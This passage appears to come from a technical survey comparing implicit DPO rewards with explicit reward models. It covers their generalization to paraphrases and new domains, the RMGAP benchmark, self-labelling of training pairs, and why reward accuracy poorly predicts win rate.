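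In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

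Lin and colleagues tested the effects of new prompts and new responses separately. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. The second test is especially relevant to DPO because a model's responses change as it trains.

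### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two kinds of model score a response. An explicit reward model computes the score from an internal vector that represents the whole response. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probability changes for the specific tokens in the response, so it depends more on the exact wording.

They prove an extreme version for one-token responses, assuming that the internal vectors stay fixed and only the output layer learns. All tokens outside the training data then keep equal implicit rewards, as in the halfway control, so accuracy on pairs of these tokens stays at 50%, the same as guessing. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the internal vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

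With longer responses, accuracy can be worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements and trained them to prefer responses that agreed. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then tested the models on paraphrases of those responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

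| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100 | 1.9 |

The implicit reward ranked nearly every paraphrased pair backwards. The paper's theory suggests this happens because, when two tokens would fit the same place in a response, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Training a model to use one expression of agreement can therefore reduce the reward for another, and training it to avoid one expression of disagreement can raise the reward for its alternatives.

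This seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rephrasings of the preferred response kept a higher average reward than rephrasings of the rejected one. The difference may come from the data. In the agreement test, every prompt had the same eight responses, so a model could separate them perfectly by recognising a few tokens. Ren and Sutherland used thousands of varied pairs, and their rephrasings may have shared more words with the originals.

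Razin and colleagues also trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward models were more accurate on UltraFeedback's own test set and more robust when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained on mathematics and treated chat and code as the unfamiliar subjects.

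An unfamiliar subject doesn't always put the implicit reward at a disadvantage. The weaker results that Lin and colleagues found on news summaries may partly reflect the change in vocabulary, since the task stayed the same.

### RMGAP and preferences stated in the prompt

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can adjust its ranking to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a set of prompts written to make that response the right choice, so a reward model that always favours the same style can't score well. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suitable for a teenagers' safety workshop.

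The most useful comparison is between a released explicit reward model and a released DPO model that share the same 8-billion-parameter base, Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3 training. The explicit reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%, where guessing would get 50%. The explicit model was ahead in all four subject areas, by 5 to 9 points. It was also better at picking the right response out of four and at keeping the same ranking when a prompt was reworded.

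The benchmark is hard for every kind of reward model. The highest accuracy was 70.0% on pairs, and no model picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time. Language models wrote all the responses and the prompts tailored to them, so the results may differ for real users. The comparison is also less controlled than those in the earlier studies because it uses finished models, whose training may have differed in more than the type of reward.

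### Labelling new training data

An imperfect ranking can still be useful for choosing new training pairs. To test this, Lin and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback. They then repeatedly sampled responses to new prompts, ranked them with either the implicit or an explicit reward, and trained the model on the resulting pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent.

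| Source of new labels | Starting model | After first DPO training | After one new round | After two new rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Explicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

The implicit reward's labels improved the model without new outside judgments, but two rounds added only 1.0 point, compared with 3.8 for the explicit reward. A gain of 1 point could be partly noise, given one small model and a benchmark of about 800 questions. The result suggests that the implicit reward can rank its own model's new responses better than chance, but that an explicit reward model is a better source of labels if one is available.

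### Reward accuracy and win rate

A model with more accurate implicit rewards doesn't necessarily write better responses, though these comparisons treat accuracy as a measure of success. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO and two variants, SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, and IPO, which uses a squared loss to keep margins near a fixed target. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

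For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no clear relation to win rate. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with win rate later in training when they measured ranking accuracy by likelihood, so the problem isn't specific to the implicit reward.

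One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far the model has moved from the reference. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted this pattern well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $b$ is positive, the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Models with a small $\beta$, which can move furthest from the reference, often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

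Win rates also improved at first as the reward of preferred responses fell below zero, then declined as it fell further. A moderate fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore compatible with better writing.

A second reason is that a model can order the test pairs correctly by relying on a feature that doesn't make its writing better. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a linear function of length to the implicit reward on the models' own summaries. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference model. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the later decline in win rate.

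In the preference-over-preference experiments, too, the most accurate model didn't write the best text. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* reports a similar result when it compares DPO with DPOP, a variant that penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO improved the likelihood-based ranking of MMLU-Pro answers by 8.2% and DPOP improved it by 6.1%. But when the models had to write their own answers, DPO got 27.1% of the questions right and DPOP got 32.6%.

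AuxDPO did best on both measures, with a 14.3% improvement in ranking and 39.3% of written answers correct. The two measures can improve together, but the comparison with DPOP shows that ranking alone is unreliable for choosing between methods.
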